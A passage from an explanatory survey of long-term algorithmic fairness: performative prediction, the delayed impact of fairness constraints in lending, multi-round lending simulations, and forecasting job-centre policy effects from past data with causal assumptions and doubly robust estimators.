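The first term, $\hat s_0$, is a model's estimate of each person's risk without intervention. The second term corrects that estimate using outcomes for people who did not receive the intervention ($D_i=0$). It gives the most weight to those who resemble people who usually received it, because the records contain few values of $Y^0$ for such people. This method is called doubly robust because it works if either the risk model or the model of past decisions, $\hat\pi$, is right. Similar formulas give the error rates.

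The consistency assumption may fail in a job centre. If clients who take the course get jobs that other clients would have got, expanding the course changes $Y^0$, the outcome without the course, for everyone else. A model's results on even the new criteria can then change once it is in use.

A bigger limitation, which Zezulka and Genin point out, is that these criteria don't measure how the policy affects inequality. If the lenders had used negative predictions to refuse every low-income applicant in group 1, home ownership in that group would have fallen to about 68%, 16 points behind group 0. A negative prediction would still have been right 70% of the time by the new standard, the same as when lenders approved 90% of these applicants, because the test doesn't depend on what lenders decide.

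### Retraining the model

An organisation could instead keep the ordinary tests and retrain the model as new data arrive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of this in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started machine-learning research on the subject. They write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data that result from using that model. The model's performative risk is its average error $\ell$ on those data:

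$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data don't change too much when the model changes.

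A stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged, doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk, which is the error measured after predictions have affected outcomes. "Performative Prediction" shows this with biased coins, though the numbers here are added for illustration. One kind of coin starts with a 70% chance of heads and another with 30%, but for every ten points a prediction lies above or below 50%, the chance of heads moves one point in the same direction. Retraining settles on predictions of about 72% and 28%, which match the resulting chances of heads. The model with the lowest error predicts 75% and 25%. Those predictions are slightly exaggerated, but they push the two chances further apart, which makes the flips easier to predict. If the coins were borrowers, the most accurate lender would be widening the gap between good and bad risks.

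Stability doesn't ensure fairness either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges applicants more interest if it thinks they will default, which makes them more likely to default. A stable model would predict their defaults correctly, including those the bank's own interest rates caused. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups who are equally qualified but not equally able to improve their features to suit the model. As the larger group learns to score higher, the model raises its cut-off. It ends up 100% accurate for that group and 88% accurate for the other, where all the errors are rejections of qualified people.

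Jin and colleagues also found that common fairness corrections can stop retraining from ever settling on one model. In one example, a method that optimises for the worst case switches between the same two models forever. They designed three alternatives that are guaranteed to converge under certain conditions. One condition limits how strongly the data can react to the model, and this limit gets stricter as the developer puts more weight on fairness. In experiments, the alternatives reduced the differences between groups in average error and in participation, but the researchers did not test equalised odds or predictive values.

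The experiments used credit records, images of handwritten digits and invented data, with simulated reactions to the model in each case, as is typical of the field. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of models. A bank might also have to wait years after each change to its model to see who defaults.

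Even then, the new records may be misleading. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied over 500,000 online applications to open accounts at a large bank. When a bank rejects an application as fraudulent, it never learns whether it was right, but banks commonly treat the rejection as a confirmed fraud when they train the next model. The researchers simulated this over four rounds, setting each model's cut-off so that it seemed to reject 5% of honest applicants. By the last round, the model was actually rejecting 30% of honest older applicants and 15% of honest younger ones. Setting separate cut-offs to equalise the groups' false positive rates didn't solve the problem, because those rates were calculated from labels that counted rejected honest applicants as frauds, so a bank could pass its own fairness test every year while the real gap grew.

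Feedback can also improve fairness. The conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values disappears when groups have the same base rate, and a policy that changes outcomes can bring base rates together. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Somerstep, Ritov and Sun proposed in 2024 to choose policies that steer the groups towards the same long-run behaviour. The later paper argues that such a policy implicitly relies on treating the groups differently along the way.

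## Can a fairness constraint harm the group it is meant to protect?

A bank can build a fairness criterion into its lending rule by approving the same share of each group (statistical parity) or the same share of those in each group who would repay (equal opportunity). Either constraint usually means more loans for the group with lower credit scores, but borrowers who default end up with worse credit records than if the bank had turned them down. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when the extra loans help the group and when they hurt it.

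### The one-step lending model

Let $\pi_j(x)$ be the share of group $j$ with credit score $x$, and let $\rho(x)$ be the chance that someone with that score repays. In the model, this chance is the same in both groups. The bank approves a share $\tau_j(x)$ of the people in group $j$ with score $x$. For any given number of loans to a group, lending to the people with the highest scores first is best for both the bank and the group, so the bank chooses a score threshold for each group.

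Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes off 150. The expected change for a borrower, and the resulting change in the group's average score, are

$$\Delta(x)=75\,\rho(x)-150\,(1-\rho(x)),\qquad \Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

A loan therefore helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repayment, $\rho(x)$, is above two thirds. A bank that earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 on a default expects to make $\rho(x)-4(1-\rho(x))$, which is positive only when $\rho(x)$ is above 0.8. If the bank maximizes profit, it rejects applicants whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 0.8, although a loan would help them on average. A constraint that lowers the threshold towards two thirds helps the group. If the threshold falls well below two thirds, the borrowers below that level lose more in total than the other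 new borrowers gain.

Liu and colleagues plot an outcome curve, with the share of the group that gets loans on the horizontal axis and the change in the group's average score on the vertical axis. The curve starts at zero, rises until the next borrower in line has only a two-thirds chance of repaying, and then falls, eventually below zero. A policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would under a bank that simply maximised profit.

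In an invented group A, a fifth of the members have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other fifths have chances of 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The outcome curve then passes through these points:

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Lowest repayment chance accepted | Change in group A's average score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | The bank's choice without a constraint |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 | Best for the group |
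| 60% | 60% | +11.3 | Slightly better than no constraint |
| 70% | 40% | +5.3 | Relative harm |
| 80% | 40% | −0.8 | Active harm |

How far parity moves the bank along this curve depends partly on the size of group A. Suppose that in group B, 80% of members have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, the bank would lend to 80% of B and 20% of A. Under statistical parity, it must lend to the same share of each group. If A makes up less than a fifth of the population, the bank's most profitable choice is to lend to 80% of both groups and accept the losses on A, so A suffers active harm. If A makes up between a third and two thirds, those losses would be too large, so the bank lends to 40% of both groups, which happens to be the best rate for A.

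Equal opportunity is more cautious in this example. If A is a tenth of the population, the bank lends to about 73% of A and the group's average score rises by 3.7 points. That is relative harm, because the score would have risen by 10.5 points without a constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity is the safer constraint under certain conditions, such as when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower. They found no general rule, and in some settings equal opportunity harms a group that parity would help. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group is so unequal internally that a profit-seeking bank already approves a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's.

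Without a fairness constraint, the bank in this model never causes active harm, because it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need for a loan to be in their interest. Liu and colleagues assume this stricter standard throughout, on the grounds that a default costs a bank the whole loan while a repayment earns it only the interest. The assumption would not hold for a lender that made money from loans its customers couldn't afford, for instance through fees.

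### An experiment with 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Black people with non-Hispanic white people and set the groups' population shares at 18% and 82%. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. In the theory, people with the same score had the same chance of repaying, but here the researchers let that chance differ by race because it did in the data. The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 were their own assumptions.

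When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank needed a repayment chance of about 91% to break even. This made it so cautious that none of the three policies caused active harm, and Liu and colleagues note that fairness constraints may do more good in such cases.

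The scores and defaults were real, but the lending policies and their effects on scores were hypothetical. Whether parity helps or harms also depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default in the invented example lowered the borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, lending to 80% of group A would raise the group's average score by 19.5 points, compared with 12 without a constraint. The policy that caused active harm would then be a clear improvement. The experiment shows that parity could harm Black borrowers under plausible numbers. Finding out whether it would requires measuring how loans and defaults affect people's credit.

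### When the bank underestimates a group

The case for a fairness constraint is stronger if the bank's scores are too pessimistic about the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank lends to fewer members of a group when it systematically underestimates them than it would with accurate scores, both without a constraint and under parity. The same holds for equal opportunity under a further condition on the errors. A profit-seeking bank therefore leaves more worthwhile borrowers without loans, so a constraint is less likely to overshoot.

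Suppose group A is 18% of the population and the bank mistakes each fifth of A for the fifth below it, so that it estimates a 75% chance of repayment for people whose actual chance is 90%. Without a constraint, the bank now lends to nobody in A, and the group's average score doesn't change. Under parity, it lends to 60% of A, stopping there because it expects larger losses from lending to more, and the average score rises by 11.3 points. With accurate estimates, parity would have led the same bank to lend to 80% of A and caused active harm.

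A bank that wants to help the group could also target the group's outcomes directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the original example, the bank would lend to 40% of A and give up half its profit from that group. To do this, the bank has to know $\Delta(x)$, the effect of a loan at each score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs only records of how earlier applicants fared, such as their savings rates two years after the bank's decision. The method produces a new model only if the records give enough confidence that the protected group will do at least as well as some chosen standard, such as the group's average under the old model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The guarantee assumes that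 the world has not changed since the bank collected the records, which becomes less likely the longer the bank waits to see long-term effects.

### What if refusal also does harm?

Liu and colleagues assume that refusing a loan leaves the applicant's credit score unchanged on average. They acknowledge that a refusal can lower the score slightly, but consider this small compared with the effect of a default. The assumption is reasonable for credit scores, but less so for someone who needed the loan to repair the car they drive to work. It would be a strange assumption about bail, because defendants who are refused bail are held in jail.

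They also give a more general formula, in which $\Delta_p(x)$ is the average effect of getting a loan and $\Delta_n(x)$ the average effect of being refused:

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\bigl[\tau_j(x)\,\Delta_p(x)+(1-\tau_j(x))\,\Delta_n(x)\bigr]$$

The results still hold with this formula if a profit-seeking bank does not lower the group's average score. But even a fairly small score penalty for refusal can make the bank lower it. Suppose a refusal lowers the score of anyone in group A by 20 points. A loan is then better than a refusal for anyone with at least a 58% chance of repaying. The profit-seeking bank, which refuses 80% of the group, lowers its average score by 5.5 points. Parity at an 80% lending rate lowers it by 4.8 points, slightly less than with no constraint. The best lending rate is now 60%, which raises the average by 3.3 points.

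### From one decision to many

People who repay one loan can apply for another, so small differences may build up. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google explored this by simulating many rounds of lending, in which each repayment raised the borrower's credit score and each default lowered it. Srinivasan (2020) describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*. A bank that followed equal opportunity made many more loans to the poorer group than a profit-maximising bank did, but the credit gap between the groups grew wider. Srinivasan points out that the constraint can therefore look good or bad depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to credit.

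The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose it approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group 2 has 300 and then 100, the bank approves 80% of group 1's creditworthy applicants over the two years and only 60% of group 2's.

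Both of these results assume that the researcher knows who would have repaid, including people the bank refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that, like a real bank, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Learning methods with ordinary fairness constraints behaved much like one with no fairness goal, and did not correct unfairness in the population as a whole. A method designed to account for the missing outcomes was as fair as one that was given everyone's true outcome.

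### Applicants who stop applying

In most of these models, applicants keep applying no matter how often the bank refuses them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, from 2019, considers what happens if they leave. A model that serves a small group badly may drive its members away, which leaves less data about them, so the next model may serve them even worse.

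Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated 1,000 loan applicants over five rounds. Applicants left after two undeserved refusals in a row, or after a single refusal if the bank was rejecting more of their contacts from their own group than from the other. With no fairness constraint, the share still applying in the second round was 27 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. This made the bank look fairer than it would have if everyone had stayed, because the people it treated worst had left.

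Parity and equal opportunity reduced the difference in who left, but increased long-term unfairness. On a scale where zero is perfectly fair, long-term unfairness reached 0.61 by the fifth round under parity and 0.33 under equal opportunity, compared with 0.24 without a constraint. A causal rule, which required that a person's future chance of approval not depend on their group, scored 0.05. The comparison favors the causal rule because the rule and the measure of unfairness come from the same earlier paper. The simulation also improves one group's features by five times as much as the other's in every round, whatever the bank decides, so some of the divergence would have happened anyway. Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to test the framework on real data.

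A larger simulation from July 2026 lets wealth affect who applies. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, created 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting wealth depends on real census records, with men richer on average by about \$13,000. Each person wants a loan of around \$30,000. Repaying it adds 17% of its value to their wealth, while defaulting or being refused leaves their wealth unchanged. The rate at which group $g$ applies at time $t$ is

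$$\lambda_g^t=f(\mu_g^t)+0.3\sum_{t_j}e^{-2(t-t_j)}$$

where $\mu_g^t$ is the group's average wealth, $f$ increases with that wealth relative to the population's, and the sum runs over the times $t_j$ of the group's past approvals. Richer groups therefore apply more, and each approval briefly encourages further applications.

The lender is a computer program that learns by trial and error. Palit and colleagues gave it either a profit goal alone or profit combined with one of six fairness targets. Three targets concern average wealth and three concern the approval of creditworthy applicants. Within each set, the lender tries to shrink the gap between men and women, raise the figure for the worse-off group, or raise the total. An ordinary learning method ended up approving nearly everyone under five of the six targets. A method that takes account of how lending changes future applications did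 better, and produced the following results when the target was to shrink a gap:

| Lender's goal | Profit, compared with profit alone | Final wealth gap between men and women | Growth in men's wealth, as a multiple of women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 100% | \$1,181,000 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 99% | \$1,087,000 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth, with a fixed weight on fairness | 65% | \$47,000 | 1.05 |
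| Profit and equal wealth, with a weight that adjusts | 17% | \$72,000 | 1.06 |

Equal opportunity achieved little because the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, after which the constraint no longer affected its decisions. But men applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given period of the simulation peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising. Under the three equal-opportunity targets, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. Under the wealth targets, almost everyone received at least one, except for 6% of men when the aim was to raise total wealth.

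Palit and colleagues recommend the equal-wealth target and say that it keeps about two thirds of the maximum profit. That figure comes from the version with a fixed weight on fairness. In the version they mainly describe, the lender adjusts the weight as it learns. That version kept only 17% of the maximum profit, and the resulting wealth gap varied a lot between runs.

They also present the equal-opportunity result as an example of the harm that Liu and colleagues described, but the constraint mostly failed to help women, which is a different problem. Defaulting costs borrowers nothing in Eutopia, so no lending policy can cause active harm. The constraint doesn't appear to cause relative harm either. The reported figures imply that women's average wealth grew by about \$360,000 with equal opportunity and \$320,000 with profit maximization alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

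Even the size of the gap can mislead, because women can be worse off under the lender with the smaller gap. A lender that approved every application ended up with a gap of \$3.3 million. One that knew everyone's true risk and made only profitable loans had a gap of \$1.5 million, but women's wealth grew only about half as fast as under the first lender.

### People who respond to the rules

People may also change their behaviour before a decision, for instance by declaring their income honestly if they think the tax office will notice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models this choice. Complying with a rule has a personal cost $c$, and a favourable decision, such as not facing an audit, is worth $r$, which the paper calls the stakes. A person complies if

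$$c\le r\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

Here TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR is the chance for someone who doesn't. If the two rates are equal, complying makes no difference to the decision, so the only people who comply are those who would do so without that incentive.

In Penn and Patty's model, a group's base rate is the share of its members who comply. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always make the base rates match, and so reconcile the competing fairness tests, by first equalising the error rates and then setting different stakes for each group. In one of their examples, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive. Rewarding only group Y for favourable decisions raises its compliance to 50%. The statistics now match, but a favourable decision benefits only members of Y.

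Sometimes the institution can keep the stakes equal, depending on how the burden of complying varies within each group. In a second example, the same strong incentive raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any incentive, and the only equal stakes that make the rates match are negative, so the institution has to penalise compliance until the rate falls to 16% in both groups. Every fairness statistic is then equal, but both groups comply less than if nobody had classified them. The model applies only where people can still change what they do, so it doesn't cover decisions based on past convictions or a medical diagnosis.

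Fairness constraints can also affect whether people become qualified. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a study from the University of Michigan, Microsoft and elsewhere, with applications to lending and recruitment. Acceptance may give people a "leg-up" that helps them improve, or it may reduce their motivation to improve. The study found that constraints help when the leg-up effect is stronger.

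### What simulations can establish

Liu and colleagues used an algebraic counterexample to disprove the claim that fairness constraints always help. Simulations are useful when too many effects interact for algebra to handle. They let researchers compare policies in the same artificial population and can show which assumptions matter. In Google's simulations, equal opportunity widened the credit gap more than profit maximisation did. In Eutopia, where defaulting costs nothing and richer groups apply more, both policies left women far behind.

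But a bank can't learn from a simulation which assumptions fit its own customers. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) concludes from one lending simulation that a single fairness intervention may not overcome long-standing gaps, and that lenders may need to keep adjusting their constraints while governments act on education and jobs. *Price of Fairness*, mentioned earlier for its limit on gaps after deployment, finds that simple policies of investing in a disadvantaged group can eliminate long-term gaps at little cost. Both findings could be right for the populations they describe. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that one-off fairness criteria miss unfairness that develops over time. This supports looking further ahead but does not settle which policy to choose.

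Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence than it seems because researchers often reuse one another's assumptions. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness in lending, policing and opioid risk scoring, takes its settings from earlier studies of those systems. Its developers acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the simulated environment, and they checked the results against other analyses instead of real outcomes. Palit and colleagues explain that better checks are difficult because existing credit datasets reflect a single lending rule, and because testing a policy on real borrowers would be unethical if researchers expected it to harm them.

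Lenders could still measure some of the quantities that these models assume. A bank could follow otherwise similar applicants just above and just below its cut-off and compare their later credit scores, savings and loan applications. It could then estimate how a loan affects people near the cut-off, but not how it affects the much riskier borrowers whom a strict parity rule might bring in.

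## How can the effect of deployment be forecast from past data?

A job centre planning a new rule for giving out training places has records of how earlier clients fared with and without training, but no data on how clients fare under the new rule. Zezulka and Genin prove that, given five assumptions, the existing records are enough to forecast the rate of long-term unemployment among women or men under the new rule, provided the centre can say who will get the places.

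Their formula for group $a$ is

$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=1\mid a)=\sum_{x,d}P_{\text{pre}}(Y=1\mid a,x,d)\;P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid a)\;P_{\text{post}}(d\mid a,x)$$

The sum runs over each kind of person $x$ and each decision $d$ that the new rule would give to anyone of that kind. It multiplies three factors:

- how often people of that kind had the outcome after that decision in the past
- that kind's share of the group
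- the chance that the new rule gives a person of that kind that decision

The records supply everything except the chance of each decision under the new rule, which has to come from the centre's plans.

### Four ways to give out the same places

Suppose a job centre has equal numbers of women and men, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men have long gaps in their careers. It has training places for 20% of its clients and has so far drawn lots for them. Its records show these rates of long-term unemployment, which are the same for both sexes:

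| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Long career gap | 60% | 40% |
| No long gap | 30% | 25% |

The centre is thinking of reserving every place for people with long gaps. They make up half of its clients, so 40% of them would get one. For women, the formula adds up those with long gaps who get training, those with long gaps who don't, and the rest:

$$0.6\times0.4\times40\%+0.6\times0.6\times60\%+0.4\times30\%=43.2\%$$

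The same calculation for men, and for three other rules, gives:

| Who gets the places | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gender gap | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients drawn at random | 45.2% | 39.8% | 5.4 points | 42.5% |
| Only people with long gaps | 43.2% | 38.8% | 4.4 points | 41.0% |
| Only people without long gaps | 47.2% | 40.8% | 6.4 points | 44.0% |
| Only people with long gaps, with equal shares for each sex | 44.0% | 38.0% | 6.0 points | 41.0% |

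The second and fourth rules train the same number of people with long gaps, so they have the same effect on total unemployment. But without a quota, 24% of women and 16% of men get training, because more women have long gaps. The equal-shares quota moves some of those places from women to men, which leaves the gender gap wider than under the lottery. An agency that looked only at the gender gap would miss that both sexes still do better than under the lottery.

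### Deriving the formula

The starting point is a rule of probability that holds for any population:

$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=1\mid a)=\sum_{x,d}P_{\text{post}}(Y=1\mid a,x,d)\;P_{\text{post}}(x\mid a)\;P_{\text{post}}(d\mid a,x)$$

Every factor here belongs to the future. If the new rule does not change what kinds of people register as unemployed, an assumption that Zezulka and Genin call "no feedback", then $P_{\text{pre}}(x\mid a)$ can replace $P_{\text{post}}(x\mid a)$. Replacing the outcome rate takes more steps:

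$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{post}}(Y=1\mid a,x,d)&=P_{\text{post}}(Y^d=1\mid a,x,d)&&\text{(consistency)}\\
&=P_{\text{post}}(Y^d=1\mid a,x)&&\text{(unconfoundedness)}\\
&=P_{\text{pre}}(Y^d=1\mid a,x)&&\text{(stable treatment effects)}\\
&=P_{\text{pre}}(Y=1\mid a,x,d)&&\text{(unconfoundedness and consistency)}
\end{aligned}$$

The future outcomes of trained clients are their potential outcomes with training. Among people with the same recorded features, these potential outcomes do not differ between those who get training and those who don't. They also match the potential outcomes of similar people in the past, which we can learn from the records of those who were trained.

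The last line makes sense only if the centre has trained some people of that kind before. Zezulka and Genin therefore also assume "no unprecedented decisions", meaning that the new rule gives a person a decision only if someone of the same kind received it in the past.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Consistency fails if the records use one name for several different things. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) reports a Swedish experiment with extra meetings for newly unemployed people. Individual meetings helped people find work, whether in person or at a distance, but group meetings did not. Caseworkers in individual meetings passed on more suitable vacancies. Suppose an agency recorded both kinds as "extra meetings", estimated their effect mostly from individual ones, and then expanded the programme with cheaper group meetings.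 Its forecast would be too optimistic even if every number in its records were correct.

Unconfoundedness is harder to check, because it concerns information that the records leave out. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a Danish job centre where caseworkers had to classify clients as ready for work or as needing preparation first. Among those who needed preparation, the caseworkers privately distinguished "light" cases, who might manage a part-time job with the right support, from "heavy" ones, for whom work seemed unrealistic. They chose not to record this distinction because they thought it wrong to put provisional judgements of people's character into a permanent file.

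Suppose that caseworkers, rather than a lottery, had chosen whom to train in the career-gap example. Half the clients with long gaps are light cases and half are heavy, and the caseworkers train only light cases from this group. Without training, 50% of light and 66% of heavy cases would stay unemployed, and training lowers each figure by 10 points. The records would show the same rates as before for clients with long gaps, 60% for the untrained and 40% for the trained. An analyst would credit training with a 20-point reduction, but 10 of those points would be due to the caseworkers' selection.

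Zezulka and Genin point out that unconfoundedness holds by design when a fully automated rule makes the decisions. This helps only after deployment, because the outcome rates still come from the period when people made the decisions. If caseworkers can override the new rule for reasons they don't record, the assumption may fail after deployment too.

The requirement that there be no unprecedented decisions is a problem for agencies that already follow a fixed rule. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges get a pre-trial risk assessment that adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. It flags an arrestee as at risk of committing a new violent crime if, and only if, the arrestee has four or more points on one scale. The county therefore has no record of what happens when a judge sees an unflagged arrestee with four points. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael,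 Greiner and colleagues (2021) worked out every result that alternative rules could have, given the data, and chose the rule whose worst possible result was best. They could safely classify more arrestees as low-risk when they gave little enough weight to preventing a new violent crime, but the method kept the existing rule when they gave it a lot of weight.

The assumption that treatment effects are stable can fail if a programme helps some people at others' expense. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested job counselling for young French graduates in 235 local labour markets, randomly varying the share of job seekers offered it in each market from none to all (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that after eight months, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely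 to have a long-term job than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no counselling. An analyst with records from only one area would have seen the 2.5-point difference but not the 2.1-point loss.

The size of this error depends on what the new rule changes. In the career-gap example, every rule trains 20% of clients, so the recorded outcomes already include the effect of that much training on everyone else. A forecast of the effect of tripling the number of training places would be less reliable. Displacement doesn't always cancel the benefit. In the Swedish experiment, treated job seekers left unemployment 4.6% faster and their untreated neighbours left 3.8% more slowly. Cheung and colleagues still estimated from an economic model that offering the meetings to everyone would lower the unemployment rate by about 0.2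 percentage points.

Strictly speaking, the no-feedback assumption is false. Some people who find work will lose it again, and their records will then reflect what the job centre did for them last time. Zezulka and Genin admit this but hope the effect is small, because the employed population is much larger than the unemployed one and the centre's policies affect it much less. The assumption looks weaker over many years, especially in the career-gap example, where a long spell of unemployment is itself a career gap. If reserving places for people with long gaps eventually reduced the share of women with such gaps from 60% to 55%, the gender gap would fall to 3.2 points instead of the forecast 4.4.

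### What if there is a recession?

A serious recession could break several assumptions at once. People from previously secure industries would register as unemployed, the centre might have to give them kinds of help that people like them had never received, and everyone's chances of finding work could fall. Zezulka and Genin reply that they want to know the policy's effect with other things equal, not to predict the economy.

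This reply works better for comparing rules than for predicting unemployment rates. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the chances of training under two rules, and $\tau$ is the treatment effect of training, the formula implies that the difference in a group's outcome rate is

$$\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,\bigl[\pi_2(a,x)-\pi_1(a,x)\bigr]\,\tau(a,x)$$

A recession that adds ten points to everyone's risk, trained or not, doesn't change this difference. In the career-gap example, reserving places for people with long gaps would still leave women's unemployment two points lower than the lottery would. But the centre would have to compare the new rule with what the lottery would have achieved during the recession, because comparing it with last year's figures would make almost any rule look harmful. If employers stop hiring, training may do less good, which would change $\tau$ and therefore the comparison between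 rules.

### Estimating the outcome rates

With only two kinds of client, the centre can find each outcome rate by counting. Real records contain dozens of features, and few people share the same combination, so the analyst has to use statistical models to learn from people who are similar but not identical.

One way is the doubly robust method that Coston and colleagues used on child welfare calls, which works if either the model of outcomes or the model of past decisions is right. They estimated outcomes without an intervention, but the method works for any decision. For person $i$ and decision $d$, it calculates

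$$\hat\Gamma_{i,d}=\hat\mu(d,X_i)+\frac{\mathbb 1[D_i=d]\,\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(d,X_i)\bigr)}{\hat e_d(X_i)}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the predicted outcome rate and $\hat e_d$ is the estimated chance that such a person received decision $d$. The second term is zero for everyone who received a different decision. If only one in five clients of a certain kind got training, the outcome model's error for each trained client is multiplied by five.

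In a hypothetical group of 100 clients with long career gaps, 20 got training and 8 of those 20 stayed unemployed. The true unemployment rate with training is 40%, but the outcome model predicts 45%. Its average error for the trained clients is five points. Each trained client counts five times, because one in five got training, so the correction lowers the estimate for all 100 clients by five points, to 40%. If instead the outcome model is right and the analyst wrongly thinks that 25% of the clients got training, the errors average zero and the wrong weights don't change the estimate. If both models are wrong, the estimate is 41%, which is still much closer than the outcome model's 45%, because the remaining error is the product of the two models' small errors.

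This property lets analysts use machine learning, which can find complicated patterns but often learns them slowly. Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, describes the procedure using Swiss job programmes. The analyst divides the records at random into several parts, sets one aside, trains both models on the others, and uses them to make predictions for the part set aside. Repeating this for each part gives everyone predictions from models trained without their own records, so those predictions cannot come from memorising their outcomes.

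The analyst can then reuse the same values of $\hat\Gamma$ to evaluate any number of rules. To forecast the outcome rate for women under a new rule, for example, she weights each woman's values by her chance of getting each decision and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}\;\sum_d P_{\text{post}}(d\mid a,X_i)\,\hat\Gamma_{i,d}$$

Rare decisions can make the estimates unstable. If only 1% of a certain kind of client got training, each trained client counts a hundred times, so a few unusual outcomes can dominate the result. Knaus found some extreme estimates for individual people and developed a version that rescales the weights to make them more stable. Neither rescaling nor the double protection against modelling errors corrects for the Danish caseworkers' unrecorded judgements. Even if both models fit the records perfectly, the estimated effect of training could still include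 differences in outcomes that come from how caseworkers selected clients.

### Why the new decision rule has to be supposed

Past data cannot reveal $P_{\text{post}}(d\mid a,x)$, the chance of each decision under the new rule, because nobody has used the rule yet. Past decisions show what caseworkers did without the score, so the forecaster has to assume a rule and forecast its effect.

For a fully automated policy, this is easy. Zezulka and Genin represent the Austrian proposal to concentrate support on people with middling prospects as

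$$P_{\text{post}}(D=1\mid a,x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }l<R(a,x)<h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

which gives support to everyone with a risk score between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $h$, and to nobody else. The supposed rule also has to fit the centre's capacity. In the career-gap example, a rule that trained everyone with a long gap would need two and a half times as many places as the centre has.

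Caseworkers who are free to depart from a score are harder to model. Some may ignore it, and others may follow it only for some clients. In their Swiss application, Zezulka and Genin therefore simulate both well-chosen and random assignments to programmes. The career-gap centre could do something similar. If half of its caseworkers reserved their places for people with long gaps and the rest kept drawing lots, the forecast would be halfway between those for the two rules. Long-term unemployment would be 44.2% among women and 39.3% among men, so the gender gap would fall only to 4.9 points. If caseworkers also made more exceptions for men with long gaps than for women, the result would move towards the forecast for the rule with equal shares, and the gap might not fall at all.

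A trial can replace some of this guesswork. In the Dane County experiment, a random process determined whether the judge saw the risk assessment in each case, so researchers could compare the judge's decisions with and without it. Such a trial shows how people respond to one tool in one place. An agency forecasting the effects of a different score, or of the same score with different instructions, still has to assume how its staff will use it.

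### Reporting a range

Since some of the assumptions are doubtful, a single forecast such as 4.4 points looks more certain than it is. Sensitivity analysis replaces it with a range by calculating how the result would change if an assumption were wrong by a given amount. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a version that needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval. If the interval for a treatment effect runs from 12 to 28 points, the evidence for any effect would disappear only if unrecorded differences between treated and untreated people accounted for at least 12 points.

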